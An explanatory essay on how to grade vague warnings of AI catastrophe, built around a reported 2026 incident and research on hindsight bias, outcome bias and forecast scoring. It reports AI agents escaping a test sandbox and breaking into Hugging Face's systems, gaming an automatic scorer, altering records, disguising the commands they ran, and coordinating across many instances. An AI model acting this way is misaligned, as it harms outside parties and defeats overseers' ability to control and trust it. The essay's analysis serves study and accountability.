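# Grading vague warnings of AI catastrophe after a partial incident

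## What makes a catastrophe warning vague, and what is a partial incident?

A *vague warning* is a prediction of disaster that leaves out when the disaster will happen, how bad it will be, how likely it is, or what would have to cause it. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports two early warnings about AI, both from mathematicians. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and less than a decade later Norbert Wiener warned that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives. A prediction that something will happen "eventually" has no date on which anyone can check it. Many later warnings also leave out the date or one of the other details.

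The gaps are easy to ignore until there is a *partial incident*, an event that resembles the predicted disaster but falls well short of it, usually in the harm done. Both the people who gave the warning and the people who doubted it can then claim that the event proved them right.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its AI models could hack. It ran them as agents, which can carry out a long series of actions on a computer by themselves, on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise an agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden answer. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment without internet access to contain the agents. Although no human had told them to, the agents left that environment, reached the internet and broke into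 the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the main attack began on July 8 and peaked on July 11–13. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and its staff stopped it. The public first learned of the attack on July 16 from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), in which the company blamed an autonomous system of AI agents running on a model it could not identify. OpenAI still did not know that the agents were its own. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any OpenAI data. An internal alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on July 19, investigators connected that activity to the attack on July 20, and OpenAI told the public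 on July 21.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, OpenAI acknowledged that one of its teams had seen agents using the internet without permission in late May, and that the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. According to Forlini, OpenAI also conceded that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. OpenAI made that judgement after the incident, so it may reflect hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more foreseeable once it is known.

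The attack did little damage for its size. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that examined the incident at OpenAI's request, counted about 700 participating agents, and Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events. The agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers. Hugging Face said they obtained a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, though in mid-July it was still checking whether any customer or partner data had been affected. In August, OpenAI likewise wrote of "limited private data", and added that agents had copied some private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI's own customers lost nothing. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other online services. No one was physically harmed. The other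 consequences were typical of a break-in. Hugging Face rebuilt machines and replaced credentials, and OpenAI delayed some of its training runs.

Even the motive took a month to establish. In July OpenAI believed the agents had gone to Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept answers they had not earned. The scorer OpenAI was using did not run the check the agents expected, so the attack gained them nothing.

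People drew different lessons from these facts. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a columnist who discloses having a fiancé at the rival AI company Anthropic complained that few people seemed ready to face the implications. The security expert Marcus Hutchins said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's July statement was a PR announcement first and an admission of fault second. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander lists the mitigating facts: a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, OpenAI had removed the guardrails, and it may have built the test environment badly. He argues that these change little, because the warnings had always described an AI that chases success at its task in ways its makers never intended.

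None of these people disputes that the break-in took place, but they disagree about which prediction it bears on. Anyone who predicted that AI agents would one day escape a test and attack an outside company unprompted was proved right in July 2026, but the break-in does not directly settle a prediction of mass death.

### A near miss with a different cause

The second case involves an analyst's use of a chatbot rather than a runaway agent. CNN reporters Lillis and Cohen (2026) described it on September 18, 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war between the United States and Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Forces began preparing to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials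 examined the report more closely and found that a special operations analyst had compiled it with help from an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, adds from CNN's story that the analyst had used AI a second time to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report. This made them look like any other report, which helps explain why the error spread.

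Much of this remains unconfirmed. The story rests on four people CNN did not name. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints a long extract in which two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two, including one of the first pair, said military aircraft were in the air. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one person's opinion. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon and the regional special operations command did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, gave no immediate answer, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

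Even if the account is right in every detail, the ship incident is a different kind of partial incident from the Hugging Face break-in. At Hugging Face, AI agents did something their makers had not intended, and the harm was real but small. On the ship, the AI only got an answer wrong, and people caught the mistake before it did any harm, but they may have averted a clash between two nuclear powers. Someone who had warned that "AI could start a war" might fairly point to the ship, but someone who had warned that AI would escape human control could not, since humans gave every order. Both people might well have used the same word, "catastrophe", for what they feared.

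### Six parts of a gradable prediction

To grade a prediction, a reader needs six things from it.

1. The event: what has to happen.
2. Its size: how many deaths, how much money, how many computers, for how long.
3. The deadline: the last day on which the event still counts.
4. The probability, as a number.
5. The required cause: what AI has to have done for the event to count as an AI disaster, and how much human help is allowed.
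6. The judge: who decides, and on what evidence.

This invented example has all of them: "Before January 1, 2028, an AI system that no human instructed to do so will break into the computers of a bank or a hospital and cause at least $100 million in damage, as decided by a panel of three named security experts. Probability: 5 percent." It is a *checkable claim* because readers who think 5 percent is far too high or far too low can still agree in January 2028 on whether the event happened. The Hugging Face incident would not have met the conditions, since the victim was neither a bank nor a hospital and nobody has reported damage on that scale.

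Anyone who writes a checkable claim gives up credit for disasters that fall just outside its wording. If agents did $90 million of damage to a bank, or $5 billion to a water company, the prediction would count as false, although most people would feel that its author was partly right. Some speakers therefore have an honest reason to prefer looser language, apart from any wish to avoid being proved wrong.

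Decision analysts have a quick check for such wordings, the *clairvoyance test*. A forecast passes if a clairvoyant could answer yes or no without asking what the forecaster meant. The clairvoyant can see the whole future, including every document and every computer's memory, but cannot read the forecaster's mind. "AI agents will break into a company's servers before the end of 2026" comes close to passing. "AI will cause a serious incident" fails because the clairvoyant has to ask what "serious" means.

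The test covers the event, its size, the deadline and the cause. It doesn't cover the probability, which a clairvoyant doesn't need, or who will judge the outcome. The missing judge matters more than it seems, because real graders are not clairvoyant. A question about what the Chinese ship was carrying passes the test because it has a true answer, but CNN's reporters could not find it. Similarly, for four days in July 2026, the question "Did OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face?" had a true answer that neither company knew. A prediction therefore needs somebody to decide what happens when the evidence is secret, late or disputed. Prediction markets and statutes have to settle such cases, so they set out rules for them in advance.

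The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent decades collecting and scoring experts' forecasts, calls language that fails the test "vague verbiage". In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with the journalist Dan Gardner, he complains that public forecasts lean on words such as "could", "might" and "may", which are compatible with any outcome, and usually come without a date. One of the book's examples is an open letter from November 2010, in which a group of economists and commentators warned Ben Bernanke, then head of the US central bank, that the bank's planned bond purchases risked debasing the currency and causing inflation. High inflation did not follow in the next few years. But the signatories had given no date, rate of inflation or probability, so they could still maintain that they had been right to warn, and their critics could not show otherwise. Tetlock's complaint is that without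 a score neither such forecasters nor their audience can learn from the result, though he does not accuse them of bad faith.

### The warnings of September 2026

Two months after the Hugging Face incident, people in the AI industry issued some unusually stark warnings. These warnings differ considerably in how specific they are.

On September 12 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that the industry should slow down. In the Associated Press's paraphrase, carried by ABC News, he cautioned that unless companies spent more time on safeguards, AI agents acting as a swarm "might be able to take over the internet" in some six to twelve months. That gives an approximate window of March to September 2027, but the rest of the warning is vague. "Take over the internet" could mean running code on most of the world's servers, controlling a few services that everything else depends on,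 or causing a week-long outage, and the clairvoyant would have to ask which. "Might" gives no probability. "Be able to" makes the claim about ability, so reaching the end of September 2027 without a takeover would not refute it, because the agents might have had the ability and not used it.

The "unless" also makes the warning hard to grade as a forecast. If nothing happens, Amodei can reasonably say that companies took more care, and some of them already have; OpenAI announced a list of new safeguards in August. Forecasters can call off a bet when its condition is not met, but here they would need to know how much more time on safeguards would have been enough. The sentence works well enough as advice. It came with a plan for companies and governments, and someone trying to prevent a catastrophe has every reason to say that it is preventable.

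Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and gave a probability: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) and Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quote Hubinger's post in the same words.

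This warning comes closest to being checkable of all those made in the autumn. The event and its size are definite, since "all humans" leaves no threshold to dispute. The deadline is September 2036. Three parts are still vague.

Hubinger's figure of ">10%" sets only a minimum, so 11 percent and 90 percent both fit it. The wording is also ambiguous, because "it" refers back to a sentence in which AI *could* kill all humans. Read strictly, Hubinger put the chance of AI becoming able to do so at more than 10 percent, which is a much weaker claim than a 10 percent chance that it does. Hubinger almost certainly meant the stronger claim, and most readers took it that way, but GDN Online kept the "could" when it reported the probability, and someone defending the prediction in 2036 could rely on the strict reading. The warning also leaves the cause open. GDN Online noted that Hubinger called the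 risk from existing models "low", was worried about future systems that improve themselves, and did not spell out how such systems would bring about extinction. It is therefore unclear whether a terrorist using a chatbot to design a plague would count as AI killing all humans. Finally, if the prediction came true, nobody would be left to mark it correct.

Coxon's own sentence is a different kind of claim, although the headlines conflated the two. Its deadline is earlier, at the end of 2029 or 2030 depending on how one counts decades. More importantly, it is about what AI developers believe. A good survey could confirm or refute it this year without showing whether the developers are right.

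The statement that a serious AI incident is "inevitable" is at the loose end of the scale, although it sounds the boldest because, taken literally, it gives a probability of 100 percent. It has no deadline, so it can never be proved false, and it doesn't define "serious", so it may already have come true. In July OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "significant security incident". A speaker who had used the word "inevitable" in June could have claimed success a month later or said that the real incident was still to come, and the wording would fit both claims equally well.

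OpenAI made a slightly more modest forecast of the same type in its first statement on July 21, when it wrote that it expected incidents like this one "to become more commonplace". Within days Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests, and in early August Meta reported a similar case. OpenAI had not said whether it meant disclosures or the break-ins themselves. The forecast came true within three weeks if disclosures count. Otherwise the answer depends on when the break-ins took place, because an attack that happened before July 21 but was disclosed later is not evidence of an increase.

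### Misbehaving and escaping control

Much of the disagreement about July 2026 concerns the first and fifth of the six parts, the event and its cause, and particularly the difference between an AI that merely misbehaves and a true "rogue AI". Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes on AI policy, draws this distinction. In Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, a rogue AI has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. Alexander classes the Hugging Face incident as misbehaviour, and asks how long it will be before some AI has both the ability and the motive to go further.

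The distinction is useful because the gravest warnings concern AI that evades control, while the incidents so far look more like misbehaviour, but the line between them is not sharp. "Escaped its servers" might mean that an AI's actions reach computers outside its maker's network, as they did in July. Or it might mean something far more serious, that the model itself, the very large file of numbers needed wherever it runs, has been copied somewhere its makers cannot delete it. "Evading human control" is also ambiguous. METR and Redwood found that the agents put a lot of work into hiding their cheating from the automatic scorer, and even altered records of what they had done. They were deceiving a program to pass a test, but the program was there on behalf of people, so a strict grader could call this a first, small instance of what Hammond's definition describes. Alexander wrote before those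 findings came out. A forecaster who wants to use Hammond's distinction in a prediction would have to decide beforehand which kind of escape counts, and whether deceiving an automatic scorer counts as evading human control.

### Turning a prediction into a score

Once a prediction has all six parts, scoring it takes one line of arithmetic. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, after Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. If *p* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome, written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then

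$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

and lower is better. (Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for "happens" and "does not happen", which doubles every figure.)

Suppose that in January 2026 two forecasters estimated the chance that AI agents would break into an outside company's servers during a test before the end of the year. The first said 10 percent and the second said 60 percent. Agents did break in, so the first forecaster scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. The second did much better, since a lower score means a more accurate forecast. If no break-in had happened, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.36. A forecaster who always says 50 percent gets 0.25 either way.

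The error is squared so that forecasters do best, on average, by announcing the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* but announces *p* should expect a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Exaggerating to raise the alarm makes the expected score worse, and so does playing the danger down to seem sensible. On a single event, the worse forecaster can easily score better by luck, so people who use the score prefer to have dozens of predictions from each person.

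The formula can't give Hubinger's warning a single score, because the ">" covers forecasts that would score very differently. If humanity is still here in September 2036, a forecast of just over 10 percent would score about 0.01, which is excellent, while a forecast of 60 percent would score 0.36, which is poor.

A partial incident causes a different problem, because *o* has to be either 1 or 0. The score for the forecaster who said 10 percent depends on how the event was worded. If the forecast was "AI agents will break into an outside company", July 2026 counts as a 1 and the score is 0.81. If it was "AI agents will cause a disaster that kills people", July 2026 counts as a 0 and the score is 0.01. If the forecaster said only that there was a 10 percent chance of AI "going badly wrong" in 2026, the score could be either, depending on who grades it.

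## How does knowing the outcome distort the grading?

Graders who know the outcome find it hard to set that knowledge aside. Hindsight bias makes the event seem more likely than it did beforehand, and many people also misremember their own predictions. The problem is worse when a prediction gives no date, size or probability to look up, because the grader has to decide what the words meant and already has a strong idea, from the outcome, of what they should have meant.

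### The founding experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the first experiments on hindsight bias in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a medical journal's reprint of that paper, describes how students in Israel read short accounts of events they were unlikely to know about. One was a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The account gave each side some advantages, since the Gurkhas were brave fighters on ground that suited them but numbered only about 12,000. The possible outcomes were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement.

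Fischhoff divided the students at random into five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four read the same passage plus a final sentence saying which ending had happened. Each of these groups was given a different ending, so three of them read something false. Everyone then estimated from the passage how probable each ending had been.

Students who had read no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 34 percent, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 percent. False endings had a similar effect. Students who believed the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38 percent, up from 21 percent among those who had read no ending. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment using four different events, which made 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who had read an ending rated it more likely than those who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

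In a second experiment, he asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, but the reported ending still gained 9.2 points. In a third, he asked students to guess the answers of other students who had not seen the ending, and the gain was 8.7 points. The differences between these gains and 10.8 could be due to chance. The third experiment is the closest to grading, because a grader has to work out what somebody else could have known.

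The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students rated the relevance of this fact at 4.3 out of 7 if they had read no ending, 5.8 if they had read that the British won, and 4.1 if they had read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who studied the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear". The same caution applies to judging the OpenAI team that saw agents using the internet without permission in late May 2026. The sighting now looks like an obvious warning, but nobody outside the company knows how many other oddities its staff noticed that spring, or how many of them came to nothing.

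Some of the increase could be reasonable, because an outcome is evidence of how likely it was. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, the first version of a study published the next year, give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After two red and two blue draws, the chance of blue looks like 50 percent. If the fifth ball is blue, it is reasonable to conclude that the chance was somewhat higher. This reasoning does not justify misremembering one's own forecast, which Fischhoff and Beyth went on to test.

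In 1972, before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow, researchers asked students to estimate the probability of each of 15 possible results of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Between two weeks and six months after the trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to recall their original estimates. They then asked which of the events the students believed had happened.

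For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had. If their memory errors had been random, about half would have done so. The share was 67 percent after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months. The pattern was less consistent for events they believed had not happened. Only 57 percent mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which could be chance.

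These errors made the past look less surprising. The students believed that about 16 percent of the events they had originally given a 5 percent chance had happened, but that hardly any of the events they *remembered* giving less than a 30 percent chance had. Other students, who had made no forecasts and only estimated what they would have predicted, showed much the same bias. Writing down a forecast does little to prevent this bias unless someone goes back and reads it.

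### How large is the effect?

Later reviews found a real but fairly modest effect. In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and called the overall effect small, with a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and rating it as likelier. They estimated that the bias would change the decisions of between 0% and about 25% of people, depending on the circumstances.

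*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found *d* = 0.39, where *d* is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. The earlier correlation converts to a *d* of about 0.35, so the two reviews agree, although the first sounds more dismissive because it called the effect "small". If estimates follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.39 means that about 65 percent of people who know the outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't, compared with 50 percent if there were no bias. The meta-analysis also found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events, so an event like the one in July may produce less bias than the average suggests.

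Recent attempts to repeat the 1975 work have produced different results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely repeated the experiment in which students had to ignore the ending. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as a success, with 890 participants and a *d* of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, *d* was 0.12.

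FORRT counts two failed replications and one successful one. But the other failed replication, from 2024, added the same questions about depression as the Brazilian study and reports its main result in almost the same words, so the two may well use the same data. The evidence suggests that the bias exists and that its size varies a good deal with the people and the material.

### What a written record can fix

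*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the research, distinguishes three forms of the bias. *Memory distortion* is misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"). *Inevitability* is the belief that events could hardly have gone otherwise ("It had to happen"). *Foreseeability* is the belief that one saw it coming ("I knew it would happen"). People can have one without the others. Someone might correctly remember having said 10 percent and still believe after July that a break-in had been bound to happen.

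A precise written record corrects distorted memories if someone checks it. It doesn't correct the belief that the outcome was inevitable, because that belief is about the world and not about what anyone said. It helps correct the belief that the outcome was foreseeable only when the person made a forecast. Someone who wrote "10 percent" in January can't easily claim in August to have known.

Writing a warning down doesn't remove the need to rely on memory if the warning is vague. Suppose a researcher wrote in 2024 that "AI agents will cause a serious incident". Rereading the sentence after the Hugging Face break-in, the researcher may sincerely feel that it described this sort of thing, but still has to remember what it meant in 2024. If the agents had done nothing worse than delete some of OpenAI's own files, the researcher might have thought the sentence meant that.

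According to Roese and Vohs, the more coherent the story people can tell about an event, the more inevitable it seems, and a surprising event produces more hindsight bias once people have found a satisfying explanation for it. By the end of August 2026, investigators had explained the Hugging Face incident with a motive, a sequence of events and a list of missed signals. These details are useful for preventing another incident, but they also make it harder to remember how things looked in June.

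### Judging a decision by its luck

*Outcome bias* leads people to call a decision bad because it turned out badly, even when they know exactly what the odds were. It is a separate mistake from hindsight bias, which distorts people's idea of how likely something was.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, showed that knowing the outcome changes how people rate a decision, even when they are told the odds. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition, and an operation would relieve his pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Twenty students rated such decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating for this one was 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, although the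 physician had the same information and took the same risk in both versions. The students Baron and Hershey asked about it agreed that they should not take the outcome into account. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people online and found the bias again.

People could easily make this mistake when judging OpenAI's decision to test its models with some safeguards switched off. Beth Barnes of METR argued that companies deserve credit for running such tests, since otherwise nobody would know what the models can do. If the agents had stayed where they were, few people would have objected to the decision. It is fairer to ask whether the decision was sensible given what OpenAI knew beforehand, and the late-May sighting counts against the company because it was available by then. Luck can also make a decision look better than it was. People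 would judge the analyst who used a chatbot to identify a Chinese ship's cargo much more harshly if the boarding had gone ahead and people had died, even though the analyst's work would have been the same.

### Tetlock's catalogue of defences

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock went back to the political experts whose predictions he had collected, once the outcomes were known. Experts whose predictions had failed seldom said that they had simply been wrong. Tetlock catalogued seven things they said instead. The table pairs each with an invented remark about AI and the missing detail that makes the remark easy to offer.

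| Defence | Invented example | What the prediction left out |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | "I said *unless* companies took more care, and they did." | How much care would be enough |
| Something from outside intervened | "Any software would have escaped from a test that badly secured." | Which causes count |
| Almost right | "They got into Hugging Face. A hospital would have been no harder." | The size |
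| Right but early | "It's still coming." | The deadline |
| The world is too unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast a technology like this." | The probability |
| It was the right mistake to make | "Better to warn too often than too late." | The probability |
| The unlikely thing happened | "I said it was improbable, not impossible." | The probability |

Any of these defences can be true. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could point to the coup of August 1991, which might have succeeded under more determined leaders. But the experts revealed their bias by using the defences unevenly. A successful prediction can also have come close to failing, and a forecaster who got the timing right may have been lucky. Yet experts whose predictions had come true seldom volunteered that they had nearly been wrong, and they endorsed the defences far less than experts whose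 predictions had failed.

Tetlock also asked some of the experts to recall their earlier probabilities. Like Fischhoff and Beyth's students, they remembered giving what happened a higher probability than they actually had. But they remembered expecting their rivals to give it a lower probability than they had in fact expected at the time.

Forecasters who make a precise prediction can still defend a miss, but they have to do it openly. If they named a figure for the damage and narrowly missed it, they can say they were "almost right", and everyone can see how close they were. Without a figure, they don't need that defence, because the prediction never visibly failed.

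### Who foresaw July 2026?

After the break-in, several people said it had been easy to see coming. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), Scott Alexander called it "the world's most predictable thing". He was responding to an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly said this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Alexander couldn't see why someone who had read the literature on AI risk would need to feel anything new. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that among AI developers an incident like this "has been expected for a long time".

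Whether they are right depends on how specifically one describes the event. Public warnings that a capable AI might pursue its task in ways its makers never intended go back many years, so Alexander's claim holds if the event is described that broadly. It is harder to find a dated warning that an AI agent would break into an outside company during a test by the summer of 2026. Toner cites testimony to a Senate committee in September 2024 that AI companies were trying to build machines able to outmanoeuvre any human, and did not know whether they could steer them. That testimony is consistent with what happened in July but did not forecast it.

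The best record on Alexander's side may be *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write that came out in April 2025. In it, a fictional company discovers in early 2027 that its AI agent could hack into other servers and copy itself there if it wanted to. *AI 2027* states that this shows ability, not desire. The real agents attacked another company's servers months before the scenario's date, but nobody has reported that they copied themselves anywhere. A strict grader would credit the scenario for the general direction but not for the event. Alexander also made one specific guess after the incident, that the unreleased model involved was GPT-6. OpenAI then said it was an internal research prototype, and Alexander admitted the mistake.

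Altman made no claim about probability, so there is less to check. A person can expect something and still be shaken when it comes. OpenAI's behaviour is better evidence of what the company expected than anyone's memory of how they felt. Its customer enquiry to Hugging Face on July 17 suggests that the people handling the matter did not seriously suspect their own agents.

Roese and Vohs report that after a failure, people who were in control of the situation tend to say they could not have seen the problem coming, which spares them blame, while bystanders tend to say they knew. Altman's reaction and those of Alexander and Toner roughly fit this pattern, though OpenAI's later concession about the early signals does not. People who fit the pattern may still be right, but what they say afterwards is weak evidence of what they thought before.

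Ajeya Cotra handled the question differently. Cotra had worked on AI risk for years and was one of the investigators for METR and Redwood Research. When their report came out at the end of August, Cotra published a list of five things that had come as a surprise:

- The scale. Cotra had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had started several helpers. In fact about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and formed large teams.
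- The messages. Cotra had taken reports of agents "leaving notes" for a misunderstanding. The main message board held more than 70,000 messages and files from less than a week.
- The goal. Cotra had thought the agents were after the test answers, not information about the scorer.
- The cooperation. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own results so that the group could learn from them.
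- The cover-up. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another.

Cotra wrote the list after the investigation, so it relies on memory too. But the mistake about the goal matches what OpenAI said publicly in July, and hindsight bias usually makes people understate their past errors. The list also limits what "predictable" can mean, because a specialist who already knew about the break-in still had a fundamentally wrong picture of it.

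*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026), by a writer who works for an AI safety organisation, contains a similar admission. The writer remembers thinking it a "ridiculous notion" that an AI would decide to escape during a laboratory evaluation. This is also a memory, not a record from the time, and it suits a story about changing one's mind. But the admission is still credible, because few people would invent a failed prediction to make themselves look clever.

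The same test applies to people who said afterwards that the incident showed only poor security, because OpenAI should have run its test on machines with no route to the internet. Someone who had predicted that AI companies would isolate their agents carelessly, and that the agents would get out and do damage, can claim a success, though that prediction is close to what the warners were saying. Someone who had written that AI systems would never attack a third party unless a human told them to made a failed prediction. If they now blame poor security, they are excusing the failure by saying that something from outside intervened. Someone who wrote nothing beforehand has no score either way. Poor security is also an incomplete explanation, because it accounts for how the agents got out but not why they then broke into another company.

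### Do any remedies work?

Fischhoff's second experiment showed that telling people to disregard what they know does very little. The best-supported remedy is to *consider the opposite*, which means explaining how things could have gone another way. Roese and Vohs describe a 1988 study in which physicians read a patient's symptoms, learned the correct diagnosis, and then judged how likely each candidate diagnosis had been. Physicians who first had to give a reason why each candidate might have been right showed less hindsight bias than the others, but they still showed some.

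Someone convinced that the July 2026 break-in was inevitable might imagine the agents finding out early that the scorer did not run the check they feared, which would have left them little reason to target Hugging Face. They might also imagine somebody at OpenAI following up the late-May sighting and closing the way out. Someone convinced that the incident was always going to be harmless could imagine Hugging Face's staff noticing it a week later than they did.

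Listing two or three alternative outcomes is enough. When experimenters asked people for ten, hindsight bias tended to grow, because people found the task hard and concluded that nothing else could really have happened.

Roese and Vohs call the method consistently effective. But in a meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, hindsight bias was no smaller in studies where researchers tried to reduce it than in studies where they didn't. Their average covers every kind of remedy, so one could work even if others don't. Still, it would be unwise to expect more than a modest improvement.

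Expertise doesn't reliably prevent hindsight bias either. The 1991 review found less bias among people familiar with the task, but the 2004 review found no relation between expertise and bias. Roese and Vohs think experts do better where they get quick, clear feedback, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters of AI catastrophe get almost no feedback of this kind.

Blind panels are useful where they are practical, because graders who don't know the outcome can't be biased by it. Where they aren't, grading early helps, since the bias grows with time. But this helps little with a warning like Hubinger's, which runs until 2036, because by then graders will have had ten years to forget what its readers took it to mean.

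## How can a loosely worded prediction be scored after the fact?

Anyone who now grades a vague warning from 2024 or 2025 has to supply the missing deadline or probability, and different graders will supply different ones. Intelligence agencies have struggled with this for decades, because their analysts write forecasts in words such as "likely" and governments want to know how far to trust them. Much of the research on scoring loose predictions comes from that field.

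### What readers take the words to mean

In March 1951 American intelligence officials warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed on the sentence, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him a few days after it went out what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. They had all approved the sentence without noticing that they disagreed, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

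Kent drew up a table that gave words of probability fixed meanings. "Probable" would stand for 75 percent, give or take about 12, and "almost certain" for 93 percent, give or take about 6. He wanted to keep "possible" for important things to which nobody could honestly assign odds. Some colleagues laughed at the table, others thought it gave language a bogus precision, and Kent gave up on making it official. He admitted his critics were right that many readers will take a word loosely even when an author uses it in a strictly defined sense.

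In a CIA survey, analysts and policy staff put odds on phrases such as "might" and "serious possibility". For "might", the most common answer in both groups was 50 percent, but about a third of the analysts and two-fifths of the policy staff gave a figure more than ten points away. For "serious possibility", the most common answer was 60 percent among analysts and 70 percent among policy staff, and only about half of each group came within ten points of its most common answer.

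A grader can't simply apply such figures to warnings about AI, but has to read each whole warning in context to put a number on it. By the survey's figures, Amodei's sentence that agents "might be able to take over the internet" would be a forecast of 50 percent, and few readers can have taken it that way. "Might" suggests a much lower probability when the subject is the collapse of the internet than when it is rain.

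### Inferred probabilities

Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) turned that kind of reading into a method in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*. They knew that readers differ widely, citing a 1983 study in which people put "likely" anywhere from 30 to 80 percent, but they hoped that several readers working from the full document would do better together.

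The researchers first list every event that a document forecasts, leaving out conditional forecasts. They stay close to the original wording, even when it is very vague. Several readers then write down the probability they think the document conveys for each event, which may differ from their own estimate. Each reader's number is an *inferred probability*, and the researchers average these numbers. If the document gives no time period, the researchers choose one.

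A separate group of raters, who never see the document, decides what happened. They get a list of events in the past tense, with no hint of whether anyone predicted them, and mark each one on a five-step scale from "true" to "false", with "I don't know" in the middle. The researchers can then score the forecasts as if the authors had given numbers.

A 2007 US intelligence estimate described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers took this to mean a 70, 30 and 50 percent chance that Turkey would do so by July 2009. One rater then judged that Turkey had done it and another judged that it hadn't, so the forecast got no score.

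Lehner and colleagues asked readers to estimate the probabilities implied by forecasts in 14 documents, mainly yearly forecasts for Iran, South Africa and Sudan from the private intelligence company Stratfor. The documents contained 237 forecast events, and for all but one of them, most readers were willing to estimate a probability. The three people who read everything agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement, although one's estimates averaged 71 percent across all the events and another's averaged 62. Judging whether the events had happened was a bigger problem. When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed 79 percent of the time, and about a fifth of the events ended up with no usable outcome.

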